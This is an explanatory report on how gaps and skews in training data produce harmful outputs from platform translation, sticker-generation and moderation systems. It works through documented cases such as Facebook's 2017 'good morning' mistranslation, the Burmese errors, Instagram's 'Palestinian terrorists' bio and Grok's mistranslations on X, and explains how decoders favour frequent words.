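# Biased training data in the translation, image and moderation systems of social platforms

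## What do these systems learn from, and what counts as bias in their training data?

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker on suspicion of incitement, because Facebook's automatic translation had turned his "good morning" into "hurt them". The police realised the mistake while questioning him and let him go, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017).

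Large social platforms use machine learning in translation systems, which put posts and videos into the reader's language, in image generators, which draw pictures from typed requests, and in moderation classifiers, which estimate how likely a post is to break the platform's rules. Engineers build such a system by giving a model many examples, called its training data, and adjusting it until its output resembles them. They don't write its rules for translating or drawing by hand. Gaps and imbalances in the examples can therefore appear in what the system does.

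### Sentence pairs, captioned pictures and judged posts

A translation system learns from parallel text, sentences paired with their translations, such as "Good morning" with "Buenos días". Given a sentence in one language, the model learns to predict the words a translator would write in the other. The number of available pairs varies greatly between languages. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) puts the number at millions for combinations such as English and German, and at thousands or fewer for some small languages.

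Those few thousand come from whatever people have already translated. For low-resource languages, meaning languages or dialects with little usable digital text, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's 200-language translation system, names the Bible and the publications of international organisations as typical sources. The Bible is convenient because every translation keeps the same chapters and verses, which makes matching sentences easy to find. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newer system for 1,600 languages and reports about 600 million Bible sentences in its training material. The paper acknowledges that these sentences cover a narrow range of subjects and that their language is often old and formal. They differ in both respects from the everyday photo captions that people post on social platforms.

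Users often get machine translations without asking for them. Meta translates and dubs reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2025), and by July 2026 it had announced fourteen languages for these translations on Instagram. Social Media Today reported in 2026 that X had rolled out automatic translation by its own AI model, Grok, to all users worldwide. Readers who prefer the original have to switch it off.

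Each training example for an image generator is a picture with some words attached. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a very large open dataset of the same name, which was built from pictures in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The words are the pictures' alt text, the line that a web page supplies in case a picture fails to load. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, then filtered out the poor matches. This removed about 90% of the data, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

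Platforms add further training of their own. In *Text-to-Sticker* (2023), Meta's researchers start with Emu, a general image model, and train it on millions of sticker-like images. They then train it on some of its own pictures, which people helped choose for how well they fit the prompt and the style. The finished model has learned to produce pictures that could plausibly accompany the given words. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) describes the company's current generator, which powers features in Instagram and WhatsApp and lets users send pictures straight to a chat, story or feed.

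A moderation classifier learns from posts labelled by whether they break a rule, such as the one on hate speech, and predicts the label for new posts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta says on its page about prioritising content for review that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, but language models have now replaced half of the requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

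Users may find their post gone, or may not notice any change. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine, noted in 2022 that Meta told users when their accounts became harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in other people's feeds.

### Three ways for the data to go wrong

The simplest defect is a coverage gap, meaning too few examples of a language, dialect, group or kind of text. The worker's greeting may be an example. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recognised a colloquial Arabic form, short for a wish that God give people a good morning. One suggested that the word is rarer in formal Arabic and so might not have appeared in the software's training texts. This is a guess by outsiders, but such gaps do exist. Alastruey and colleagues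 write that the big multilingual text collections over-represent formal and religious writing and have too little dialect and colloquial speech.

The number of sentence pairs captures only part of this. The same paper calls a language low-resource below one million pairs, extremely low-resource below 40,000 and zero-resource below 1,000. Translation quality tends to rise with the count, but some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs translate well, probably because they closely resemble a bigger language, and a few with more than a million translate badly, perhaps because the text is poor or all of one kind. Labelling errors also make the count less reliable. Some data in an Arabic dialect may carry only the general code for Arabic, so a tally can show plenty of Arabic and hide a shortage of the dialect that a particular user writes. Lists of supported languages can hide similar gaps. Meta's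 *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that its newer moderation systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before. That is a large extension, but it doesn't show how well the systems handle any one dialect.

A skewed association is a different defect, in which two things appear together in the training examples more often than the intended use warrants, though the examples may be plentiful. If most captions that mention a nationality belong to war photographs, the model learns to associate that nationality with weapons. *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts*, an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, summarises press reports from November 2023 that fit this pattern. Requests containing "Palestinian" or "Palestine" produced images of children and men with guns, while similar requests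 about Israelis produced neutral or positive images. The stickers alone are not enough to establish which training examples lay behind them.

Label bias is systematic error in the judgements that people attach to training examples. One moderation case illustrates it. In April 2021 a Facebook user wrote in Burmese about cutting off money to Myanmar's military, and swore at "ta-yote", a word that can mean either China or the Chinese. Four reviewers, all from Facebook's Burmese team, judged the post to be hate speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, overturned them in its *Myanmar bot* decision. It found that the user was attacking a state, which the hate speech rule did not forbid.

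Facebook told the Board that it read the phrase as aimed at the people as well as the country unless the user made clear that only the country was meant. It also indicated that it had used the post in classifier training as an example of hate speech. In a language that uses the same word for a country and its people, this default pushes every doubtful label in the same direction, which biases the training data more than one wrong label among thousands would.

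### Why an accurate copy of the web can still be biased

The word "bias" has two easily confused meanings. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. The sample leaves some people out or measures some of them wrongly. Societal bias is an objectionable social structure that the data may record accurately. In the paper's example, perfectly measured crime figures would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect a society's injustices, including its choice of what to define as a crime.

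Web data adds a further complication because the web does not represent the world accurately. Suppose that 30 of every 100 captioned pictures mentioning a certain nationality show a weapon, because photographers mostly go there to cover a war. A dataset that keeps this proportion represents the captioned pictures accurately but misrepresents the people, since hardly any of the country's children carry guns. A user who asks for a sticker of a boy from that country wants a picture of a boy, regardless of how well the dataset represents either the captions or the people.

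Whether a dataset is biased depends on what one compares it with, and for a skewed association the comparison is with the intended use. This makes bias partly a matter of opinion, since somebody has to decide what a use warrants. A search tool for news photographs should return the weapons, and a request for a soldier may well justify a rifle. The judgement is not difficult for a child's sticker, though, and declining to make it means accepting whatever proportions the captions happened to have.

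Statistical bias need not be unfair to anyone. Too much scripture in the training data, for example, can make translations stiff for every reader. Bias becomes a question of fairness when the errors harm some people more than others. Mitchell and colleagues report a similar popular usage, in which a model is biased if its predictions are unjustifiably worse for disadvantaged groups. A translation system that handles English greetings but fails on colloquial Arabic ones is biased in both senses.

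These defects need different repairs. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, observes that adding examples from the excluded parts of a population is the right fix for a biased selection if nothing else is wrong with the data. More colloquial Arabic would probably help a translator. More war photographs would not improve the stickers, and more Burmese posts labelled by the same default rule would only reinforce the classifier's error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise notes that training data used in courts can represent a population properly and still reflect and amplify past discrimination.

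Other papers divide the subject differently and use other terms. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes representation bias, roughly a coverage gap, and measurement bias, which includes faulty labels. Its third relevant term, historical bias, applies where the world as it is conflicts with the values that a model ought to serve. Many skewed associations are historical bias, but some come from how people write captions on the web rather than from the world.

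### Moderation failures, and how one system feeds another

A platform can fail at moderation by removing or restricting a post that its rules allow, or by leaving a harmful post up. BSR calls these over-enforcement and under-enforcement, and found both kinds of error in Arabic and Hebrew content from May 2021. Under-enforcement is harder to measure, and Meta had no specific metric for it.

The term also covers harmful content that the platform's own tools produce, such as a mistranslation or a sticker of a child with a gun. This stretches the term, since neither is a removal decision. They belong with the other failures because the platform publishes the output itself, usually without a reviewer checking it first. The platform also can't attribute this output to a user, as it can with a threat that a user posts.

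There is a second reason to treat the systems together, which is that the output of one can become the input of the next:

post → machine translation → classifier's score or reviewer's reading → removal, demotion or no action

The 2017 arrest happened the same way, but with police officers instead of a reviewer. Meta says in *How review teams work* (2024) that when its technology is unsure about a post, the post goes to reviewers with the right language expertise. But *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) cites a leaked company document that describes Facebook machine-translating borderline posts so that English-speaking reviewers could rule on them.

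Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin phrases from that document, along with the English translations that the reviewers would have seen. One phrase meaning "you go die" had become "Monkey". They showed the English versions to people in the United States and the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, and asked whether each broke the usual rules on hate speech, violence and sexual content. The two groups differed significantly on three of the four phrases. Mandarin readers were more likely to object to the original of "Monkey" and to an insult that the software had softened to "thief". English readers were more likely to object to "Die loyal fans", a garbled translation of a jibe at somebody's supporters. A bad translation can therefore hide abuse from a reviewer or make a post look worse than it is.

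The experiment is small and cannot show how often either thing happens on Facebook. The respondents were not trained reviewers, and the Americans and Taiwanese differed in more than the text they read. The researchers also dropped 99 of their 274 English-language respondents because they had objected to two or more plainly harmless control posts, such as a birthday greeting.

If Meta trains on every reviewer decision, as it says, then enforcement errors can also enter the training data. A reviewer who passes "Monkey" as harmless has in effect labelled a death wish as harmless, and the next classifier may learn from that label. In the Burmese case, collecting training data led to enforcement. Facebook had automatically sampled a reshare of the post as material for its classifier. A reviewer judged the reshare to be hate speech, so Facebook deleted it, and an automated account then sent the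 original for review as well. The original, which about half a million people had seen and none had reported, came down the day after its author posted it.

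## What have platforms' translation tools got wrong, and who was harmed?

### The 2017 arrest, step by step

On 15 October 2017 the worker posted a photograph of himself at a building site in Beitar Ilit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Magid reports that he was smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette, and that his one-word Arabic caption wished people a good morning. He was arrested after Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

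A police spokesperson told The Jerusalem Post that officers had acted on "a report that was filed by civilians", as quoted in Morgan's *Palestinian man arrested after Facebook wrongly translates post*. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* reports that there were several such complaints. The photo showed a builder next to a bulldozer, and with the false caption it looked to the police like a plan for an attack, because attackers had used construction vehicles before. In 2014 a Palestinian man had hijacked an excavator, killed a pedestrian and overturned a bus.

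Haaretz, the Israeli newspaper that broke the story, reported that officers arrested the man before any Arabic-speaking colleague had read the post, and released him after a few hours. The Jewish Press (2017) adds that he kept insisting he had written "good morning", and that the police released him after bringing in an Arabic reader. He later deleted the post and declined to speak to The Times of Israel.

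In a statement included in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group, apologised for the disruption to the man and his family. He said that the company's systems had made an error and that it had taken steps on "this particular issue", but he did not say what had caused the error.

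Much of this account comes from Haaretz. Police spokeswoman Luba Samri told the news agency AFP only that officers had detained a Palestinian for questioning over suspected incitement on Facebook, and had "immediately released" him when the suspicion proved false. The police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's further details, according to the AFP report in Arab News, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). But Smith writes in *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing ‘good morning’ on Facebook* (2017) that the West Bank district police confirmed the details, including the translation mistake, to Haaretz. Different police offices may have given different answers.

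Facebook admitted the mistranslation, so that claim does not depend on Haaretz. Another newspaper reported the civilian complaints, citing the police. But the other outlets relied on Haaretz for the detail most damaging to the police, that nobody who knew Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest.

Software produced the false caption, but the arrest also depended on people's decisions. Facebook chose to show the public machine translations of colloquial Arabic, in this case with a link inviting readers to rate the result. Some readers called the police, who treated the translation as the man's own words and arrested him before finding an Arabic reader. Arresting him before checking the translation is the hardest part to defend. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that anyone who knew the language could see the mismatch, so the check that freed him would have taken only a moment before the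 arrest. Facebook could repair one translation, but any other error could lead to the same result if officers act on translations they haven't checked.

### Why "good morning" may have become "hurt them"

Outsiders have had to guess at the cause. Haaretz reported that, according to Arabic speakers, the "English transliteration" used by Facebook was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". The Language Log post questioned why a transliteration into English letters would be involved, and suggested "a human misunderstanding of the computer misunderstanding".

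Readers of the blog did better by comparing spellings. Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels, so words that sound quite different can look nearly the same.

| Arabic word | Consonants | Rough meaning | Difference from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| يصبحهم | y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | may God give them a good morning | (the caption itself) |
| يذبحهم | y-dh-b-ḥ-h-m | he will slaughter them | one letter replaced |
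| يصبهم | y-ṣ-b-h-m | hurt or afflict them | one letter missing |

The Jewish Press gave the "slaughter" reading as the explanation. But one of the blog's commenters pointed out that "slaughter" is a common verb, so a system that had interpreted the word that way would probably have produced "slaughter" rather than the milder "hurt". The word with a letter missing fits the English output better. A commenter who works through the candidates notes that translation systems of the time sometimes replaced, dropped or added a letter when processing an unfamiliar word.

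Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the caption's verb, "to attack by morning", which would explain the Hebrew translation. He had never come across this sense and thought it very odd for software to use it, like taking "draw" in "Can you draw them?" to mean "disembowel".

The Hebrew and English outputs may also come from one mistake. Translation systems often translate into English first when they have too few sentence pairs to translate directly, in this case from Arabic to Hebrew. The Hebrew verb in the screenshot can mean "harm" as well as "strike", so an English "hurt them" could have become the Hebrew that newspapers translated back as "attack them". No one outside Facebook has been able to test any of this.

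There is firmer evidence that the word was hard for machines in general, since Quartz found that Google Translate also got it wrong, giving the harmless "become them". Facebook had finished moving to a new translation system based on neural networks only that August. According to the AI Incident Database, Ayan said at the time that the informal language and slang on Facebook made its translation task different from the usual one. The evidence is consistent with a shortage of colloquial training text, but also with some other fault in the new system.

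### Burmese: a hidden threat and an accidental insult

A bad translation can also make a threat look harmless. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes a Burmese post from August 2017 that urged readers to "kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar." Facebook translated it into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The word "kalar" is an insult aimed at the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country over the following year amid a military crackdown.

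Facebook told Reuters that its translation team was working on accuracy, and that it used a different system to detect hate speech. If so, the rainbow mistranslation did not keep the post online. But a company official acknowledged that the detection system struggled with Burmese script because of how screens often display the fonts. Reuters found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on the site.

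The harm from the translation was therefore narrower than the harm from Facebook's overall failure in Myanmar. An English-speaking journalist or human rights worker who checked this post would have seen nonsense instead of a call for murder. The leaked document cited by Lien and Vishwanath suggests that English-speaking reviewers sometimes relied on such translations. That would have made the consequences worse, but nothing connects the practice to this post.

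Facebook switched Burmese translation off on 28 August 2018, thirteen days after the Reuters investigation appeared. A spokeswoman said that the article and feedback from users had prompted the decision, according to a Reuters report in The Irrawaddy. Readers who didn't know Burmese lost the good translations along with the bad. The same report says that in April Facebook had published a Burmese version of its content rules in which a sentence about keeping abuse off the service came out as "we take our role seriously by abusing our services". It isn't clear whether a person or a machine made this mistake.

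Facebook's translation feature was back by January 2020, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, posted a statement about the visit on her official page, and the English translation repeatedly called Xi "Mr. Shithole". The feature also translated a news headline as "Dinner honors president shithole".

This time Facebook gave a cause, saying that its Burmese data did not include Xi's name and that its system had produced a guess, according to The Wire's *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (2020). A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the system replaced a word it could not translate with one of similar syllables. Padilla's *Oh Xit* (2020) reports that he also said tests had turned up the same obscenity for several Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi".

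People who knew Burmese found this plausible. Kenneth Wong, who teaches the language at Berkeley, at first suspected a deliberate insult. He changed his mind after reading the original, because the name sounds like *chi kyin phyin*, words for excrement and buttocks. Julian Wheatley, whose analysis appears under Language Log's *President Shithole* (2020), matched the name to the phrase syllable by syllable and reached much the same conclusion, though he still called it "a bit far-fetched". Google Translate handled the name correctly, so the problem lay in Facebook's system rather than in Burmese. The gap in coverage is surprising because the name belongs to the leader of a neighbouring great power.

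Facebook's translation of Xi Jinping's name as "Mr. Shithole" mainly caused embarrassment and suspicion. The chairman of the China Myanmar Friendship Association thought Facebook might have done it on purpose, because there were likelier translations of the name, but said the apology made it possible to forgive. Journalists noticed the error before the company did, and the correction took more than 24 hours, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr. Shithole* (2020).

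### Insults added to a whole group

Xi's case was an example of added toxicity, an insult, threat or obscenity that appears in a translation but not in the original. It does more damage when the insult matches a prejudice people already hold. In 2017 a mother in El Paso posted a photograph of her children with the affectionate word "Mexicanitos" ("little Mexicans"), and Facebook translated it as "wetbacks", a slur for Mexican immigrants. Quartz reports that she complained publicly.

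The best-known example comes from Instagram in October 2023, in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. One user's profile bio contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". When he pressed "See translation", according to the technology news site 404 Media, Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

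The user was not Palestinian and was testing the problem after a friend told him about it. He then removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag, leaving only the Arabic, and the translation was "Thank God". After he posted about the glitch, the translation of the full biography became shorter but still contained "Palestinian terrorists".

The test showed that the system could translate the Arabic phrase correctly, so a lack of examples of that phrase is an unlikely explanation. The insult appeared only when something identified the user as Palestinian. But because he removed the word and the flag together, the test cannot show whether either alone was enough. A fuller test would have tried each separately, then substituted other nationalities.

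Meta apologised for "a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed it. Six days later it had still not explained the problem, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Some people suspected a disgruntled employee or political interference. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suspected the training data, since a model trained on web text will have processed many sentences that pair Palestinians with terrorism. Nicholas argued that the system could not pull the association "out of thin air".

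Their explanation is the most natural one, but both researchers said they could not be certain. Nicholas did not know whether the bias would lie in the English text, the Arabic text or somewhere else, and the remedy would depend on the answer. Meta would not tell 404 Media which translation model Instagram was using. The people harmed had written a short religious phrase on their own profiles, and Instagram presented them to others as terrorists at a time when such an accusation could be dangerous.

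In a similar complaint in 2026, an X user said that Grok had made his Persian post antisemitic in English by changing "operatives of the evil Mohammad" to "evil Zionist and Jewish operatives". He and others shared screenshots, according to *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026), an article by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es. The translation made the user himself look like a bigot and insulted Jews in words he had not written.

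### False statements in the author's name

Some errors are serious even though they insult nobody, because readers take a translated post as the author's own statement. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Instagram's English version of the post wrongly announced his own death, beginning "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", and then gave a garbled description of his visit to the actress's body.

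The chief minister's media adviser wrote to Meta, calling its translations from Kannada "frequently inaccurate and, in some cases, grossly misleading". The adviser asked the company to suspend them until they were reliable and to work with Kannada experts to improve them. The adviser also warned that many users might not realise they were reading a faulty machine translation, according to Orie in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. Kannada is widely spoken, and in the early 2010s it had roughly 60 million speakers, three quarters of them native.

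Meta apologised and said that it had fixed the issue. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* gives the cause as a machine translation error by the company's model, but that only restates the complaint. The fix was also poor. By the Friday of that week, the English version no longer announced the chief minister's death, but it now had the dead actress paying "his last respects". Meta did not say whether it would suspend Kannada translation, according to the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister ‘dead’*.

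Grok's errors on X are often more fluent. One Spanish post, with more than four million views, asked only "What is your opinion on Israel?" Screenshots and videos from several users show an English version in which the author calls Israel a resilient nation with a rich history and vibrant culture before asking for the reader's opinion. Grok seems to have answered the question as a chatbot would and presented its answer as the author's words. Translation researchers call fluent output that the source text does not support a hallucination. By the time Maldita.es tried the post, the error had gone, and users had added a note warning about it.

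Maldita.es reproduced another kind of error, in which the translation changed the country a post was about. A viral Spanish post with a video of an apparent clash with police opened with a Spanish flag and the words "In Spain". The flag and the words changed to France when the fact-checkers set their account to French, and to Italy when they set it to Italian. In another post, "a Spanish woman" became an Italian one. Several of the affected posts carried messages against immigration or claims about violence against women, so the translations gave readers in other countries false evidence about these issues where they lived. A shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause, since Spanish, French and Italian are among the languages with the most text.

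In July 2026, Grok translated harmless posts into obscene ones, according to screenshots described in *Twitter's "AI" translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026). It turned the description of a video of a man making coffee into a claim that he was masturbating on a commercial flight, and a post of a video-game clip into pornography about a stepmother.

Holwerda, a former translator, thinks the cause is obvious. The web is full of pornography, he argues, and the developers probably trained the model on a lot of it. He may be right, but his only evidence is the output, and he reports no explanation from X. He also worries that a woman's harmless post could reach her parents translated as pornography, in a place where that could get her hurt, but he does not know of an actual victim.

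The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Original and output | Company's explanation | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Arabic, 2017 | Greeting → "attack them", "hurt them" | An error, cause not given | Arrest and hours in custody |
| Facebook, Burmese, 2018 | Call to kill → sentence about a rainbow | None for this error | Incitement hidden from English readers |
| Facebook, Burmese, 2020 | Xi Jinping's name → obscenity | Name missing from the data, so the system guessed | Insult, suspicion of intent |
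| Instagram, Arabic, 2023 | "Palestinian", flag, praise of God → "Palestinian terrorists" | A "problem", cause not given | Users labelled as terrorists |
| Instagram, Kannada, 2025 | Condolences → the author's death | Machine translation error | False news of a politician's death |
| X, 2026 | Harmless posts → sexual descriptions | None reported | Obscenities in users' names |

Xi's case is the only one in which the company named a cause that outsiders could check against the language. The harms differ mainly because of who read the translations. "Hurt them" is less shocking than several other phrases in the table, but people who could make arrests read it.

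The list is also skewed towards errors that somebody important or well connected noticed. A chief minister's media adviser can write to Meta, and a president's visit attracts journalists, but an ordinary Kannada speaker whose condolences are mistranslated has no such help and may never find out. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such errors happen, and the true number is probably far higher than the press reports suggest.

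### What changes when translation is the default

Most of these errors could have occurred whether translations were shown automatically or only on request, but that choice affects how many people see an error and whether they recognise it as one. In 2023, Instagram users had to press "See translation". X has shown translations by default since April 2026, when Grok replaced Google's translator. X's head of product at the time, Nikita Bier, said the aim was to give posts in any language a global reach.

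The most obvious effect of translating posts by default is that more people see each error. If a million people who don't know a post's language view it, and 2% of them would have pressed a button to translate it, default translation raises the number who see a mistranslation from 20,000 to a million. Facebook said in 2017, before this change, that it translated about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz. If just one in a million of those translations went badly wrong, there would be 4,500 such errors a day.

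Readers are also less likely to suspect a mistake when they haven't pressed a button to translate a post, because someone scrolling through a feed in their own language can easily forget that a machine wrote the text. Better fluency makes this worse. A sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar looks broken, but a post that begins "In France" doesn't look odd.

Authors, meanwhile, may not see what their translated posts say. A Spaniard who uses X in Spanish sees the original post, and Maldita.es had to change its account's language to see the other versions. Replies can then make no sense to the author. One French-speaking user correctly warned that the viral police video could not be from France because no French officer dresses that way, but the author had never claimed that it was.

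Default translation also brings posts an audience their authors may not have wanted, even when the translation is accurate. In *推特是全世界人民的弱智吧*, a Chinese essay on the change at X, 黄瓜汽水 (2026) describes an obscure user who complained in Spanish that his penis was too small. The post reached a huge foreign audience, and he asked why so many people had come to look.

The same essay is mostly enthusiastic about the feature, and there is a real case for it. The essay describes Koreans, Russians, Turks and Brazilians discovering that they share complaints about work and family, and it praises Grok for translating slang and swearing naturally where Google's version was stiff. Most people would never have pressed a button to translate those conversations. Wide exposure can also reveal errors sooner, as it seems to have done with the question about Israel, but mainly in posts that millions of people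 see.

A more cautious design would show the original beside the translation, or leave translation off for languages and kinds of post where it often fails. Karnataka asked for a version of the second option. Either would be somewhat less convenient, but readers who can see the original at least know there is something to check.

Meta is now following X towards automatic translation. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Threads tests automatic post translations* that Meta's social network Threads began a trial in December 2026 in which people in the United States automatically see Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts in English. Until then, they had to tap a "translate" option. Some users have objected that machine translations can be inaccurate and that hiding the original could confuse conversations. All three languages have far more digital text than Burmese or Kannada, which should help. But Spanish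 and French do too, and Grok still wrongly placed a Spanish video in France.

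## How does skewed training text lead to a harmful translation?

A translation system writes its output one piece of a word at a time. At each step it chooses a piece that is likely, given the sentence it is translating and the words it has already written. If the sentence is unlike those in the training text and provides little guidance, the choice depends mostly on what was common in that text.

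### How a translator chooses its words

The software first splits text into subword pieces. Common words stay whole and rare ones break into fragments, so that a fixed vocabulary can cover words that never appeared in training. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes a system with a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces. It split the surname "Elabdellaoui" into six fragments and copied it correctly. It also split "einkesselte", a German verb for closing in on someone, into four fragments, but mistranslated it, so that a sentence about police surrounding a man became one about police stabbing him.

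An encoder turns the pieces into lists of numbers that represent each piece in its context, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the translation. At step t the decoder gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability:

P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x)

Here x is the original sentence, y_1 … y_{t−1} are the pieces written so far, and y_t is the next one. Training raises the probability of the pieces that appear in the example translations. General language models such as ChatGPT usually have no separate encoder and receive the original sentence as part of their instructions, but they choose each piece the same way.

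If x carried no information at all, the formula would describe a program for writing plausible English that had nothing to do with the post. Real cases are less extreme. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The decoder must choose between "greet them" and "hurt them" for an unfamiliar dialect word. The word fits "greet them" twice as well, but "hurt them" is five times as common in the training text. Multiplying fit by frequency gives:

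- greet them: 2 × 1 = 2
- hurt them: 1 × 5 = 5

"Hurt them" gets a probability of 5/(2 + 5) = 5/7, or about 71%, even though the evidence in the post favors the greeting. A familiar word might fit the greeting 50 times better than it fits "hurt them", which would give the greeting a probability of 50/55, or about 91%. The same skew therefore does little harm when the training data covers the word well, and the most harm when it covers the word poorly.

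A real network learns the combined probability from its examples instead of storing fit and frequency as separate numbers, but if it learns them well, it will behave roughly like this calculation. Translation systems usually output the most likely wording they find instead of drawing one at random, so a system that gives "hurt them" a 71% probability can output it every time. This is a form of bias amplification, in which a model's output is more lopsided than its training data.

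Harmless versions of the same error are easy to find. *Ara-HOPE* (Alabdullah, Han and Lin, 2025) tested three systems on translating 200 tweets from Levantine Arabic into standard Arabic. One tweet altered the stock greeting "may you be well every year" to wish a man humility, but Jais, a language model built for Arabic, translated it as the stock greeting. A commenter on the 2017 Language Log post complained that Facebook had translated the ordinary Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" at Hanukkah and was still doing so at Passover. Christmas greetings are surely the most common holiday greetings in English, which would explain the error, though the commenter had no way to check whether this was the cause.

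### Where the misleading patterns come from

Koehn and Knowles measured how well translation systems perform when their training text differs in kind from the text to be translated. They trained separate German-to-English systems on laws, medical documents, software texts, translations of the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each system on all five kinds of text. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table shows some of the scores.

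| Training text | Score on laws | Score on the Koran | Score on subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 31.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five kinds | 30.5 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

Subtitles are the closest of these to chat, and the systems trained on laws or scripture were useless on them. The system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." An older kind of system, which assembled translations from stored phrases, usually scored a little higher on unfamiliar material. It also left unfamiliar words untranslated, so a reader could see that something was wrong. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) found the same contrast, with neural output on unfamiliar text mostly fluent but often failing to convey the meaning.

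The last row of the table shows that broad training data largely solves this problem. Similarly, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that M2M-100, a family of models that learned 100 languages from 7.5 billion sentences, did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia. Language models do better on unfamiliar subjects than the earlier systems did, but *Salute the Classic* (2024) still found a significant drop in quality. Colloquial Arabic is probably a harder case than medicine, because the web has plenty of medical text.

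Spelling adds to the difficulty because Arabic dialects have no standard for it, so one word can take several forms, and each form may split into different pieces. Guerreiro and colleagues introduced misspellings, wrong capitals or a stray common word into English sentences that their models had translated well, then counted how often the translation collapsed. For low-resource languages the average was between 0.06% and 0.3% of sentences, depending on the model, and for high-resource languages it was almost zero. These rates are low, but the test used formal English with small errors, so they are weak evidence of how models handle a dialect without standard spelling.

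Automatic mining produces another kind of bad example. Software looks for web pages that seem to be translations of each other, for instance because their addresses differ only in a language code, and then matches their sentences. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had 51 volunteers check up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language portions of five web datasets. In the three datasets that contained parallel text, with every language counted equally, the share of correct sentence pairs was 76% in ParaCrawl, 29% in CCAligned and 24% in WikiMatrix.

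When the researchers weighted the languages by size, the figures rose to 83%, 54% and 51%, so the small languages had the worst data. Fifteen of the 205 portions had no correct sentences. The volunteers marked about 5% of the CCAligned pairs as pornographic, again counting languages equally. The figures are rough because some volunteers used dictionaries to judge languages they did not know, and the sample deliberately favoured small languages. But the volunteers were also told to forgive minor mistakes, so the real quality may have been lower.

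A mismatched sentence pair directly teaches the model a false translation. Web text can also include the output of older translation software, which passes its mistakes on to the next system.

Translating through English takes two steps, and either can introduce an error. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only 81% of the time. English also drops information, such as whether "you" is a man or a woman, which Arabic and Hebrew both show. Direct translation can still be worse. Guerreiro and colleagues tested language pairs with little or no direct training text, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, and one of the M2M models hallucinated in nearly half of the translations.

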